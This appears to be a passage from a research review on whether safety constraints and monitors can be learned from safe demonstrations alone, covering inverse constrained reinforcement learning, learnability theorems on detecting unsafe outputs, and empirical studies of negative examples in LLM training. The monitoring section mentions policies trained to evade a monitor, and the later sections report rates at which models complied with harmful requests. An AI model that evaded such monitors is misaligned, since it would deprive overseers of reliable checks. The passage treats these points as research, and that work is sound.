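Researchers now usually study these problems as inverse constrained reinforcement learning, in which a learner infers constraints from the behavior of an agent that maximizes a reward while obeying them. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that different combinations of rewards and constraints can explain the same demonstrations. Most methods therefore assume that the reward is known and look for the smallest set of constraints that explains the behavior.

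Yue, Li and Liu (2024), in *Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, show what remains ambiguous even with a known reward. They divide the actions available in each state into three groups:

- Actions the expert takes, which must be acceptable.
- Actions the expert avoids although they would bring more reward, which must violate the constraint.
- Actions the expert avoids that would bring no more reward, which they call non-critical.

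The expert would avoid non-critical actions whether or not they were forbidden. Yue and colleagues treat them as allowed because they want the smallest constraint that explains the behavior, so this is a convention, not a finding. Their algorithms choose where to explore in order to estimate the expert's policy and the environment efficiently, with bounds on the number of samples. But even perfect knowledge of both would leave the non-critical actions undecided. (In an informal summary, they also count an alternative with equal reward as a violation if it departs from the expert's path. Their formal condition doesn't support this, and an expert with two equally good safe routes may simply use one of them.)

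On the machine, the learner can infer from the output-maximizing run at (15,11) that the 105 settings with higher output are unsafe. If it makes no assumption about the shape of the safe region, the other 294 settings are non-critical, and 215 of them are unsafe. A robot that also maximizes output would not choose any of these. If its owner later tells it to save power, it may choose (1,1), which is unsafe.

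Baert, Leroux and Simoens (2023), in *Learning Safety Constraints From Demonstration Using One-Class Decision Trees*, found this kind of failure when they transferred learned constraints between tasks. Their method draws boxes around the features of expert behavior, forbids everything outside them, and then drops rules that a reward-seeking agent seldom breaks. Simulated robots had to avoid the same kind of hazard while either reaching a goal or pushing a box. When a simple robot pushed a box under constraints learned from the goal task, its safety cost was 54.5, compared with 26.2 under constraints learned from pushing. Constraints learned from pushing reduced the safety cost of the goal task from 27.9 to 4.5, but also reduced the reward from 13.9 to 0.5. Baert and colleagues justify their safe region by the convexity argument of Lindner and colleagues, but a union of boxes is not generally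 convex, so that guarantee does not apply.

Demonstrators may also avoid states that are not violations. A car moving at full speed toward a wall two meters away has not hit it, but a careful driver would never be in that position. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025) uses the term for such a set in its title; here, a backward reachable tube is the set of states from which a violation can no longer be avoided. That set depends on the car's brakes and the wall's position, so a constraint of this kind learned from one car could be wrong for another.

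### Computed negatives in recent work

Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, compute negative examples without knowing in advance how the robot moves. They first train a model of its movements on safe expert data. The method then makes 64 random variations of each short stretch of expert behavior and predicts their outcomes over 24 steps. It adds an estimate of the reward still to come, so that a variation cannot score well by rushing into a bad position. If a variation does better than the expert's actions, the method uses it as an unsafe example. They prove that such a variation must break the constraint if the expert is globally optimal and the predictions and estimates are exact. They do not expect these conditions to hold exactly in practice.

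The second part of the method uses the demonstrations directly. At an optimum, any small change that would increase the reward would break a limit, so an expert who stops where the reward is still rising has probably reached one. If the form of the limit is known, a single trajectory can be enough to estimate it. For a simulated running robot that had to stay above position −3, the method estimated the limit at −2.98. For a four-legged robot with the same limit, it estimated −2.05, which is too cautious. Zhang and colleagues link this error to demonstrations that fit the conditions for optimality less well.

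In four simulated mazes, the full method's unsafe region overlapped the true one by 0.707 on average, where 1 is a perfect match. The best earlier method reached 0.425, even though it had also received data that could include violations. For every method, the test marked the 15 percent of positions with the highest scores as unsafe, so it measured how well each method located the unsafe region but not whether it could determine the region's size.

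Zhang and colleagues also ran five harder tasks with simulated walking and running robots. The table gives the average number of violations in 1,000 steps.

| Task and limit | Earlier method | New method, known reward | New method, learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, speed | 87.5 | 2.8 | 7.1 |
| Ant, joint movement | 82.3 | 15.3 | 89.4 |
| Hopper, foot angle | 110.6 | 17.6 | 65.1 |
| Half-cheetah, position | 83.0 | 54.3 | 133.5 |
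| Walker, speed | 170.1 | 74.3 | 138.0 |

With a known reward, the new method had fewer violations on every task, though results often varied widely between runs. The constraint learner used about 50,000 recorded steps of safe expert behavior per task. (The policies in the final test also trained on other data that could include violations, after the learned constraint had filtered it.)

When the method also had to learn the reward, violations rose on every task, and on two of them it did worse than the earlier method. Zhang and colleagues partly fixed this by training the learned reward to match how the true reward changes from point to point. That training requires knowing the true reward, so Lindner and colleagues' objection still applies.

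### Evidence that could settle the question

New safe runs can show that the learner has prohibited something safe, but they can't show that it has missed a constraint. For example, if the learner has inferred that nothing above temperature 14 is safe and an operator then runs the machine safely at 15, the learner's assumption about the demonstrators was wrong.

A stronger test is to change what demonstrators stand to gain. If operators usually avoid temperature 16 and still avoid it when it would double their pay, a limit is a more likely explanation than habit. Recording the same people with the constraint removed, as Scobee and Sastry did with their walkers, shows what they would otherwise do. For a dangerous machine, this would have to be done in a simulator. Giving demonstrators many different goals also helps, because a setting that is non-critical for one goal may be the best choice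 for another. In the class where at most one of 400 settings is forbidden, an operator whose favorite setting is the forbidden one reveals it by choosing another. An operator who chooses their favorite shows only that this setting is allowed. To establish that no setting is forbidden, the learner therefore needs demonstrators with 400 different favorites.

Designers can also have an expert check a random sample of the computed negatives. If the expert examines 59 and finds that all are unsafe, the designers can be 95 percent confident that at most 5 percent of the whole collection is mislabeled. The expert has to recognize unsafe behavior, but nobody has to perform the behavior.

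## Is it enough to act safely, or must unsafe behavior be recognized?

Checking whether behavior is safe is harder in one respect than behaving safely. A robot that only has to behave safely can keep to actions it is sure of, while an expert who checks safety has to judge whatever someone else proposes. In software, a policy produces actions, and a monitor decides whether all of a policy's actions are safe. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's theorem shows that positive examples are enough to learn a policy in the limit for any countable class of infinite concepts. Positive examples often aren't enough to learn a monitor.

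### A theorem about detecting false outputs

Amin Karbasi, Omar Montasser, John Sous and Grigoris Velegkas proved this in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*. They studied hallucinations, the fluent but false statements that language models produce. The target K contains all true statements, and G contains everything the model might output. The mathematics is the same if K is the set of safe settings and G is the set of settings a policy uses.

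At each step, the detector receives one more item of K and can check whether particular items belong to G. It then outputs whether G lies entirely inside K. It succeeds if, for every target K in the class, every set G and every text, its output is correct from some step on. The theorem is that a countable class has such a detector exactly when the class is identifiable from text.

One half of the proof builds a detector from a learner that identifies the target. At step t, the detector takes the learner's current guess and goes through the first t items on a fixed list of all items. It flags G if any of these items is in G but not in the guess. Once the guess is correct, the detector never flags a safe G, and it flags an unsafe G as soon as it reaches G's first unsafe item.

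The other half builds a learner from a detector. At step t, the learner runs the detector on each of the first t candidate concepts, as if each were a model's output. It then guesses the first candidate that contains every example so far and that the detector does not flag. The examples eventually rule out any candidate that lacks part of the target K. Positive examples can't rule out a candidate that contains all of K and more, but the detector eventually flags it for having items outside K. Only finitely many candidates precede K, so the learner settles on K.

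Karbasi and colleagues illustrate their model with the class that contains the multiples of 1, the multiples of 2 and so on, and claim that it has no detector. Their own theorem implies that it has one, because the number i alone is a tell-tale for the multiples of i. The learner can guess the multiples of the greatest common divisor of the examples it has seen. If a text of the even numbers begins 12, 18, 4, the learner guesses the multiples of 12, then of 6, then of 2, which is correct, and it never changes its guess again. *Language Generation and Identification From Partial Enumeration* (2025) uses greatest common divisors in the same way to identify a family of languages.

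### A policy that nobody can monitor

In the class where at most one of infinitely many settings is forbidden, a learner can acquire a policy that eventually stops making errors. An operator may also want to monitor a policy that uses every setting. That policy is safe only if no setting is forbidden.

The adversary that keeps any learner from identifying this class also defeats the monitor. It withholds one setting until the monitor flags the policy, which the monitor must eventually do in case that setting is forbidden. The adversary then shows that setting and withholds another. If this never ends, the policy was safe all along, and the monitor has raised infinitely many false alarms. So the same safe runs can train a policy but can't train a monitor for the policy in this example. The argument also works for a policy that uses only every thousandth setting.

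It does not work for a policy that uses finitely many settings. A monitor can flag such a policy until someone has demonstrated every setting the policy uses, which eventually gives the correct verdict for any class of concepts. So the theorem does not prevent monitoring a machine with 400 settings, although the monitor may raise false alarms for a long time.

Many real monitors evaluate one action at a time instead of a whole policy. Such a monitor can avoid ever passing an unsafe action by flagging every action outside the closure of the demonstrations. This soon works well for rectangles. In the class with at most one forbidden setting, however, the closure contains only the demonstrated settings, so the monitor flags every new action. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's standard requires a learner to output new items, so the monitor would flag everything that learner outputs.

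A less cautious monitor for this class could flag only the smallest setting that nobody has demonstrated. If a setting is forbidden, the monitor will eventually flag only that setting. Until then, it may let a policy use the forbidden setting, and we can't tell from the safe runs when that risk has ended.

### What labels change for a monitor

If every item eventually appears with a correct label, a detector exists for every countable class. Karbasi and colleagues use a very simple one that flags G as soon as an item labeled negative belongs to G. Its verdict changes at most once. An alarm is always justified, but no alarm means only that none of the policy's unsafe actions has been labeled so far.

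This detector uses neither the positive examples nor the hypothesis class. It also does not need to identify the target, although a learner with Gold's informant can do so. A single negative example is enough to detect a particular unsafe policy if it is an action that the policy would take. Unsafe actions that the policy never takes can remain unlabeled. Karbasi and colleagues leave open how many negative examples a detector needs in general and what happens when some labels are wrong.

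They see the result as theoretical support for training language models on human feedback. The support is loose because the theorem assumes that every false statement eventually receives a label, while human raters check only a tiny share of what a model could output.

### Learning from a harmful language as well

Anastasopoulos and colleagues study a learner that gets some negative examples, but perhaps not all. The learner sees one stream of strings from a true language K and a harmful language H, each labeled with the language it came from. The safe language is K \ H, the part of K outside H.

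In safe identification, the learner must eventually name K \ H. Anastasopoulos and colleagues use the integers to prove that this is impossible for some classes. In the cases that matter, K contains every integer. The harmful set H always contains zero and the positive even numbers. It may also contain all the negative numbers, none of them, or only those from −1 down to some limit.

The proof applies Gold's argument to the harmful language. The adversary starts as if no negative number were harmful and waits until the learner names the corresponding safe set. It then shows −1 as harmful, waits until the learner removes −1 and nothing else, shows −2 as harmful, and so on. If the learner makes the expected change every time, then every negative number is harmful and only the positive odd numbers are safe, so the learner has infinitely often named a set that is too large.

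Anastasopoulos and colleagues attribute the result to missing negative examples, concluding that with only some of them, "the inferential power of the learner does not increase". Their own construction does not support this explanation, because no negative example is missing from it. Every number in the construction belongs to K, so every unsafe number is harmful and eventually appears labeled as harmful.

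The learner lacks positive examples of the safe language, since any number shown as an example of K may later turn out to be harmful. If someone certified numbers as safe, the learner could identify the safe language from those numbers alone. It would guess the positive odd numbers until it saw a certified negative number such as −4, and then add −4 and everything below it. If it later saw a higher certified negative number, it would extend the guess up to that number. Without certified examples, the learner has the reverse of Gold's problem, because harmful examples never show that a guess is too small.

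Negative examples can help even when the learner sees only some of them. Suppose the settings come in blocks of ten and at most one block is unsafe. Safe runs alone cannot identify the target, for the usual reason. But if an unsafe block always produces at least one unsafe run eventually, the learner can guess that everything is allowed until it sees that run. The run then identifies the whole block, so the learner doesn't need labels for the other nine settings.

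The theorem shows that some classes remain unlearnable. For others, a partial set of negative examples works as well as a complete one, provided the learner eventually sees every safe example and, for every guess that is too large, a negative example that refutes it.

### Why safe generation can be as hard as identification

In safe generation, the learner must eventually output only new strings from K \ H. If K \ H is empty or finite, it must instead report that nothing safe is left.

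Anastasopoulos and colleagues argue that safe generation is at least as hard as identification. Their proof uses a safe generator to identify an unknown target language from text. For any two candidate languages that fit the examples, the learner makes up a stream in which the first is the true language and the second is the harmful one. If the generator cannot produce a string from the first that is outside the second, the learner concludes that the second contains the first. It then sorts the candidates so that each language comes before any that contain it, and names the first language in the sorted list.

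This proof has a gap because it assumes that by some finite time, every wrong candidate that could be sorted ahead of the target has been eliminated, but there may be infinitely many such candidates. The made-up streams provide only information about which candidates contain which others, and Gold's theorem shows that even an ideal learner given all of it from the start would fail.

The conclusion can be rescued with the detection theorem. The learner makes up examples of a candidate and presents them as the true language, but it presents the real examples of the target as the harmful language. If the candidate lies inside the target, nothing is safe, and the generator must eventually keep reporting this. Otherwise it must eventually keep producing strings. The generator thus serves as a detector, and a detector is enough for identification. (For this to work, each item needs infinitely many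 copies, such as a setting combined with a run number, so that a difference of one setting counts as infinite.)

Errors of this kind sometimes occur in such a young field. Li and Zhang recorded 405 claims from 30 papers for their library of computer-checked proofs and found that 14 were inconsistent or contradicted as stated.

Suppose a machine can be set to infinitely many temperatures and pressures, every setting completes the task, and the harmful settings cover either all temperatures or all but one. The learner must eventually propose settings at the safe temperature if there is one, and report that there is none otherwise. The adversary keeps temperature 1 off the list of harmful settings until the learner proposes a setting there. It then lists temperature 1 as harmful and holds back temperature 2, and so on. If this never ends, every setting is harmful, and the learner has made infinitely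 many harmful proposals.

The learner fails here because it can't tell when no temperature is safe. If it were allowed to propose anything in that case, it could always propose the lowest temperature not yet listed as harmful, and it would succeed whenever a safe temperature existed. Even with this allowance, the learner would still fail on some classes, because it may also be uncertain which language is the true one, and what is safe under one hypothesis may be harmful under another.

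### When safe generation is possible

Safe generation is possible if every candidate for K has infinitely many strings outside every candidate for H. The learner chooses a small candidate for K, as Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm does, and a large one for H. For H, it can take the first candidate on its list that contains all the harmful examples so far. Earlier candidates that lack a harmful string eventually drop out, so the learner settles on a language that contains all of H. This language may be larger than H, so the learner may avoid some safe strings too. But by assumption, the small candidate for K still has infinitely many strings outside it, all of them safe.

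The task is also possible if K and H share only finitely many strings, even when H is infinite. The learner can generate from K as usual. Every shared string eventually appears in the stream, and after that the learner never outputs it, because its outputs must be new.

Anastasopoulos and colleagues conclude that narrow definitions of harm are achievable, while an overly broad one can make the task intractable. The theory supports this conclusion when a broad definition leaves the learner unsure whether anything safe remains. A broad ban that is known precisely causes no such difficulty, as long as infinitely many safe strings are left. For example, a ban on every string that contains the word "bomb" is easy to obey.

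### How much of this applies to real monitors

An engineer might object that these results, like Gold's, concern the worst case and set no time limit on learning. Karbasi and colleagues reply to the first point that their results carry over to randomly generated data. Angluin's second result on random texts makes this plausible when nobody knows how often demonstrators use each safe action. If designers do know this, a monitor can treat an action's absence from the demonstrations as evidence that it is unsafe. The objection about time remains, because it may take a very long time for randomly chosen labeled items to include a policy's only unsafe action if that action is rare.

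The standard is also strict because it treats a policy as unsafe if it has a single unsafe output, however rare. Karbasi and colleagues suggest studying detectors that only check whether the density of false outputs exceeds some threshold. An expert can estimate how often a policy errs in use by checking a random sample of its outputs, just as one can check a sample of computed negatives.

In other respects the theory is too optimistic, because it assumes clean examples. In the class where exactly one setting is forbidden, correct safe runs are enough to train a monitor. But Li and colleagues showed that the target can become unidentifiable if a single record falsely lists the forbidden setting as safe. The monitor then cannot tell whether a policy that avoids only setting 7 is safe. A learner that only has to propose new settings is unaffected, because the forbidden setting is already in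 the records and so is no longer new. *Characterizing the Effect of Noise in Language Generation in the Limit* (2026) reports the more general result that generation remains possible for every countable class as long as the share of false examples tends to zero.

Real monitors can also use information that the theorem's detector lacks. Karbasi and colleagues describe SelfCheckGPT, which needs no labeled errors. It samples several answers from a language model and treats contradictions between them as a sign of error. The theorem does not rule this out, because its detector can check only whether the model might produce a statement, not how consistently it does so. But SelfCheckGPT will tend to miss a false answer that the model gives every time. Karbasi and colleagues also describe a method by Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell that uses a model's internal states, and its training data includes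 sentences labeled as false.

Researchers could test how far the theorem limits a particular kind of monitor by training it on growing collections of safe demonstrations and testing it on unsafe actions it has never seen, while holding its rate of false alarms on new safe actions fixed. If the share of unsafe actions it misses keeps falling toward zero, the designers' assumptions about what is safe are probably strong enough to replace negative examples. If the share levels off and then drops when the researchers add a few labeled unsafe actions to the training data, safe demonstrations were not enough. The test should include policies trained to evade the monitor, because their unsafe actions will be concentrated where the monitor is weakest, and a random sample of unsafe actions may include few from there.

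## Do trained models gain from negative examples?

The theorems concern learners that may face any target in a class. A large language model's design and vast training text already make it favor some answers over others. Those preferences might serve the same purpose as negative examples, in which case labeled mistakes would add little. Researchers have tested this by training the same model with and without negative examples, mostly on questions with right and wrong answers and sometimes on harmful text.

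Developers pretrain a language model on a large body of text and then fine-tune it on a smaller set of examples. The model gives a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). These probabilities add up to 1, so training that raises the probability of correct answers has to lower the probability of other outputs. So even when a model is trained only on correct answers, an answer's absence from the training data counts to some extent as evidence against it, as it did for Horning's learner.

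### Wrong answers to science questions

Hamdan and Yuret (2025), in *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, fine-tuned Mistral-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model, on multiple-choice grade-school science questions from the ARC benchmark. They trained one copy on 6,615 questions with their correct answers, and a second copy on the same questions, each paired with a randomly chosen wrong option. They then combined the two copies into a system that chose the option whose log-probability under the first copy most exceeded its log-probability under the second.

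On 1,172 new questions, the original model scored 60 percent, the copy trained on correct answers 66 percent, and the combined system 81 percent. Doubling the number of correct answers added less than one point on average, so the gain is not explained by the combined system having twice as many examples. Most of the improvement came as the number of wrong answers rose from 64 to 256. The results were similar when the original model replaced the copy trained on correct answers, so that fine-tuning used no correct answers.

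Fine-tuning on correct answers hardly lowered the probability of plausible wrong ones, while the second copy learned to identify these wrong answers. Plausible wrong answers were also the most useful negative examples. When the wrong answers were unrelated text, such as "is playing the piano" in reply to a chemistry question, the combined system reached only 70 percent. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) builds on this finding by training a separate model to write incorrect solutions with plausible reasoning.

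The test only required choosing among given options. The wrong options in the training and test questions came from the same benchmark, so the second copy may have learned partly how test writers make up wrong answers. Unrelated text, which could not have taught it that, accounts for only 4 of the 15 points gained over training on correct answers alone.

### Rewarding successes or penalizing failures

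In reinforcement learning on math problems, a model writes its own solutions and a program checks the final answers. For *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B this way on 7,500 problems from the MATH dataset. In each round, the model wrote eight solutions to each of 1,024 problems, so the number of correct and incorrect examples depended on how often it was right. One version of the training only raised the probability of correct solutions, and another only lowered the probability of incorrect ones.

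The table gives the percentage of test problems solved in a single attempt and in at least one of 256 attempts. PPO and GRPO are standard algorithms that use both correct and incorrect solutions.

| Training | MATH, 1 attempt | MATH, 256 attempts | AIME 2025, 1 attempt | AIME 2025, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| Correct solutions only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
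| Incorrect solutions only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| Both, PPO | 76.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 |
| Both, GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |

Penalizing failures was enough to raise single-attempt accuracy nearly as much as using both signals. Rewarding successes alone made the model's solutions less varied, so that with 256 attempts it solved fewer MATH problems than before training. (AIME 2025 is a competition with 30 problems, so the gap between 53.3 and 43.3 percent is three problems.)

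A penalty lowers the score of a wrong token but does not identify the right one. Suppose the model gives a wrong token probability 0.5 and two alternatives 0.3 and 0.2. The penalty changes their scores in the proportions −0.25, +0.15 and +0.10, so the alternative that was already more probable gains more. Zhu and colleagues conclude that penalties refine a model's existing knowledge and do not introduce new behavior. Their second model, Qwen3-4B, can answer with or without a long stretch of reasoning first. With that reasoning, it solved 94.5 percent of the MATH test problems on the first attempt. Training with penalties alone raised its score without the reasoning to 94.0 percent, while training with rewards alone brought no improvement.

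Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, found a case where training on positive examples alone worked about as well as training on both positive and negative examples. They trained the same Qwen2.5 model on a set of about 860,000 problems, with four solutions to each of 1,024 problems per round. Their method RAFT++, which discards every incorrect solution, raised average accuracy on three math benchmarks from 23.6 to 56.1 percent. GRPO, which also learns from incorrect solutions, reached 56.3 percent. With Llama-3.2-3B, RAFT++ reached 27.6 percent and GRPO 28.4 percent. A simpler method that penalized every incorrect solution did worse than RAFT++ on both models, reaching 53.9 percent with Qwen2.5 and 24.2 percent with Llama.

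Xiong and colleagues traced much of the harm to problems on which all the model's solutions were wrong. GRPO in effect skips these problems. Training on them may do harm because, when the model gives the right answer almost no probability, penalizing one wrong answer mostly makes other wrong answers more likely.

These two studies conflict less than they seem to. Xiong and colleagues measured average accuracy per attempt, and by that measure the correct-only version in the MATH table also comes within 2.5 points of the best. They too found that training on successes alone quickly made the model's output less varied, and that GRPO overtook it after a slower start. RAFT++ also needs a checker that can recognize wrong solutions, even though it never trains on them, and someone who has only a fixed set of safe demonstrations has no such checker.

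### Imitating incorrect solutions

Some researchers use "negative examples" to mean incorrect solutions that the model learns to imitate. In *Learning from Mistakes*, Tian, Ma and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned one version of Qwen2.5-7B on correct solutions to math problems and another on the same number of incorrect solutions. Both versions averaged 53.5 percent on math benchmarks. On general reasoning benchmarks, the version trained on incorrect solutions scored 66.2 percent, compared with 51.4 percent for the version trained on correct ones. Tian and colleagues attribute the difference to the greater variety of the incorrect solutions, many of which contain sound steps.

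Training a model to imitate incorrect solutions can work less well than training it on correct ones. In *Unearthing Gems from Stones* (2025), Qwen2.5-14B did 5 to 10 percent worse across benchmarks when trained on 19,000 incorrect solutions than when trained on 19,000 correct ones.

Neither comparison tests the theory of negative examples, because the training didn't mark the solutions as wrong. But they show that a wrong final answer is a crude label for a whole solution, because it doesn't show which steps were wrong, just as an accident at the end of a long trajectory doesn't show which step was unsafe.

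### Safe text alone, or harmful text as well

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, pretrained copies of Olmo-1B, a one-billion-parameter model, on the same 20 billion tokens of filtered web text. They added text from 4chan, an anonymous forum with much abusive content, in proportions from 0 to 25 percent. The best results came at about 10 percent, or roughly 2 billion tokens.

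Before any further treatment, the extra text made the model more toxic, raising its toxicity score on the Toxigen benchmark from 41.4 to 49.5 out of 100. But simple classifiers could distinguish toxic from harmless text more accurately when they used the internal activations of a model trained with 25 percent 4chan text. The toxicity was also easier to remove. After training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, the model with 10 percent 4chan text scored 27.5, compared with 38.9 for the model trained without it.

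Li and colleagues also steered the models by shifting their activations away from toxicity, which makes them worse at predicting ordinary text. When steering worsened prediction by about the same amount in both models, the one trained with 4chan text scored 8.2 on Toxigen and the clean one scored 19.8. On a second benchmark, Real Toxicity Prompts, they scored 14.3 and 13.3, so the advantage of training with 4chan text depends on the test.

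The 4chan text was unlabeled during pretraining, and both models received labels only in the later treatments. The experiment therefore shows that labeled negatives can be more useful to a model that has already seen similar material, not that unlabeled harmful text makes a model safe.

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) compared models with 1.7 billion parameters in *Safety Pretraining*. They gave each model safety training, then fine-tuned it on harmless math problems, which tends to erode safety training, and measured how often it complied with harmful requests.

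| Pretraining text | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered web text | 38.8% |
| Only text rated safest | 43.8% |
| Safest text and harmful text rewritten to explain its risks | 33.6% |
| The same, plus refusals of harmful requests | 25.1% |
| The same, plus lessons on why such requests are harmful | 20.0% |
| The same measures, plus harmful text with a warning tag | about 8% |

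Training only on the safest text gave the worst result, but most of the later improvement came from other positive examples rather than negative ones. A refusal is a positive example of how to respond to a harmful request, and the rewritten texts and lessons are safe too. Together they reduced the rate from 43.8 to 20.0 percent by covering situations close to the boundary, which the safest web text leaves out.

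Only the last row adds labeled negative examples. The tag also made possible a search method that discards the half of the candidate continuations most likely to lead to the tag, so the tag alone may not account for the whole drop to 8 percent. When Maini and colleagues introduced the tag only during fine-tuning, about 30 percent of harmful requests succeeded. (Every model's safety training included harmful requests, so even the one pretrained on the safest text had some contact with them.)

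*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) used the same kinds of text with a budget of 600 billion tokens, and varied when the rewritten and tagged material first appeared. Before fine-tuning, the model trained only on safe text was the least safe under ordinary sampling. The safest models started on safe text alone and received the rewritten and tagged material after 20 or 60 percent of training. A lack of factual knowledge does not explain the difference, since the model that switched at 60 percent scored 5.8 percent on a trivia benchmark and the model trained only on safe text scored 6.0 percent.

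The best timing for detecting harmful text differed from the timing that made ordinary output safest. Classifiers using the models' activations separated safe from unsafe text best when tagged harmful text was included from the start of training.

### A detector built from safe prompts

In *Trust The Typical*, Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) report that a detector can do very well without any harmful examples. They collected about 40,000 safe prompts and used three pretrained models to turn each one into a point in space. Their detector flags a new prompt if its position relative to the safe points is unusual. When set to catch 95 percent of the harmful items in OffensEval, a collection of offensive posts, it wrongly flagged 2.0 percent of safe prompts, compared with 75.2 percent for the best competing detector.

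This evidence is weaker than it looks because the harmful items came from OffensEval, while the safe ones came from the same kinds of instruction data as the 40,000 prompts. A detector could therefore score well by telling social media posts from instructions. However, Ganguly and colleagues also report 75 percent fewer false alarms on a benchmark of harmless prompts that look harmful, and this shortcut would not obviously produce that result. A fairer test would use safe and harmful items from the same source, matched in topic and style.

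Finding the threshold at which a detector catches 95 percent of harmful items also requires harmful examples. A designer who has only safe prompts can measure how often the detector raises a false alarm, but not what share of harmful items it misses.

### What these studies can show

None of these results contradicts the theorems. A model trained on positive examples may do well because its inductive biases suit the task.

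A pretrained model may also have seen negative examples already. Web text contains wrong answers and abuse, often with replies that correct or condemn them, so a model fine-tuned only on correct answers has not learned from positive examples alone. Hamdan and Yuret think it unlikely that a few hundred wrong answers could teach a model the science in their test, and conclude that the model already had the knowledge. Their experiment therefore measures how well negative examples bring out existing knowledge, which may be quite different from how well they teach an unfamiliar boundary.

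Most benchmarks also resemble the training data and are scored by average performance. A model can gain 15 points on such a benchmark and still allow a rare action that destroys a machine.

To settle the question, researchers would have to control pretraining as well as fine-tuning. They could invent thousands of machines with hidden safety rules, including many pairs in which one rule allows everything the other does and more. They would pretrain one group of models on text that never mentions such machines, and another on safe and unsafe runs of other machines. Each model would then learn a new machine from the same number of labeled runs, drawn at random from that machine's safe settings. In some versions, the researchers would replace a few of the safe runs with unsafe ones, either random or near misses. As the number of labeled runs grows, they would test the actions each model proposes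 and its judgments of unsafe settings just beyond the boundary, including rare ones.

If errors keep falling in both groups when the models are shown only safe runs, their built-in biases are enough for learning rules of this kind. If errors keep falling only in the second group, negative examples are necessary but can come from other tasks. If errors level off in both groups and adding a few near misses then eliminates them, the difficulty that the theorems describe does occur in trained models.
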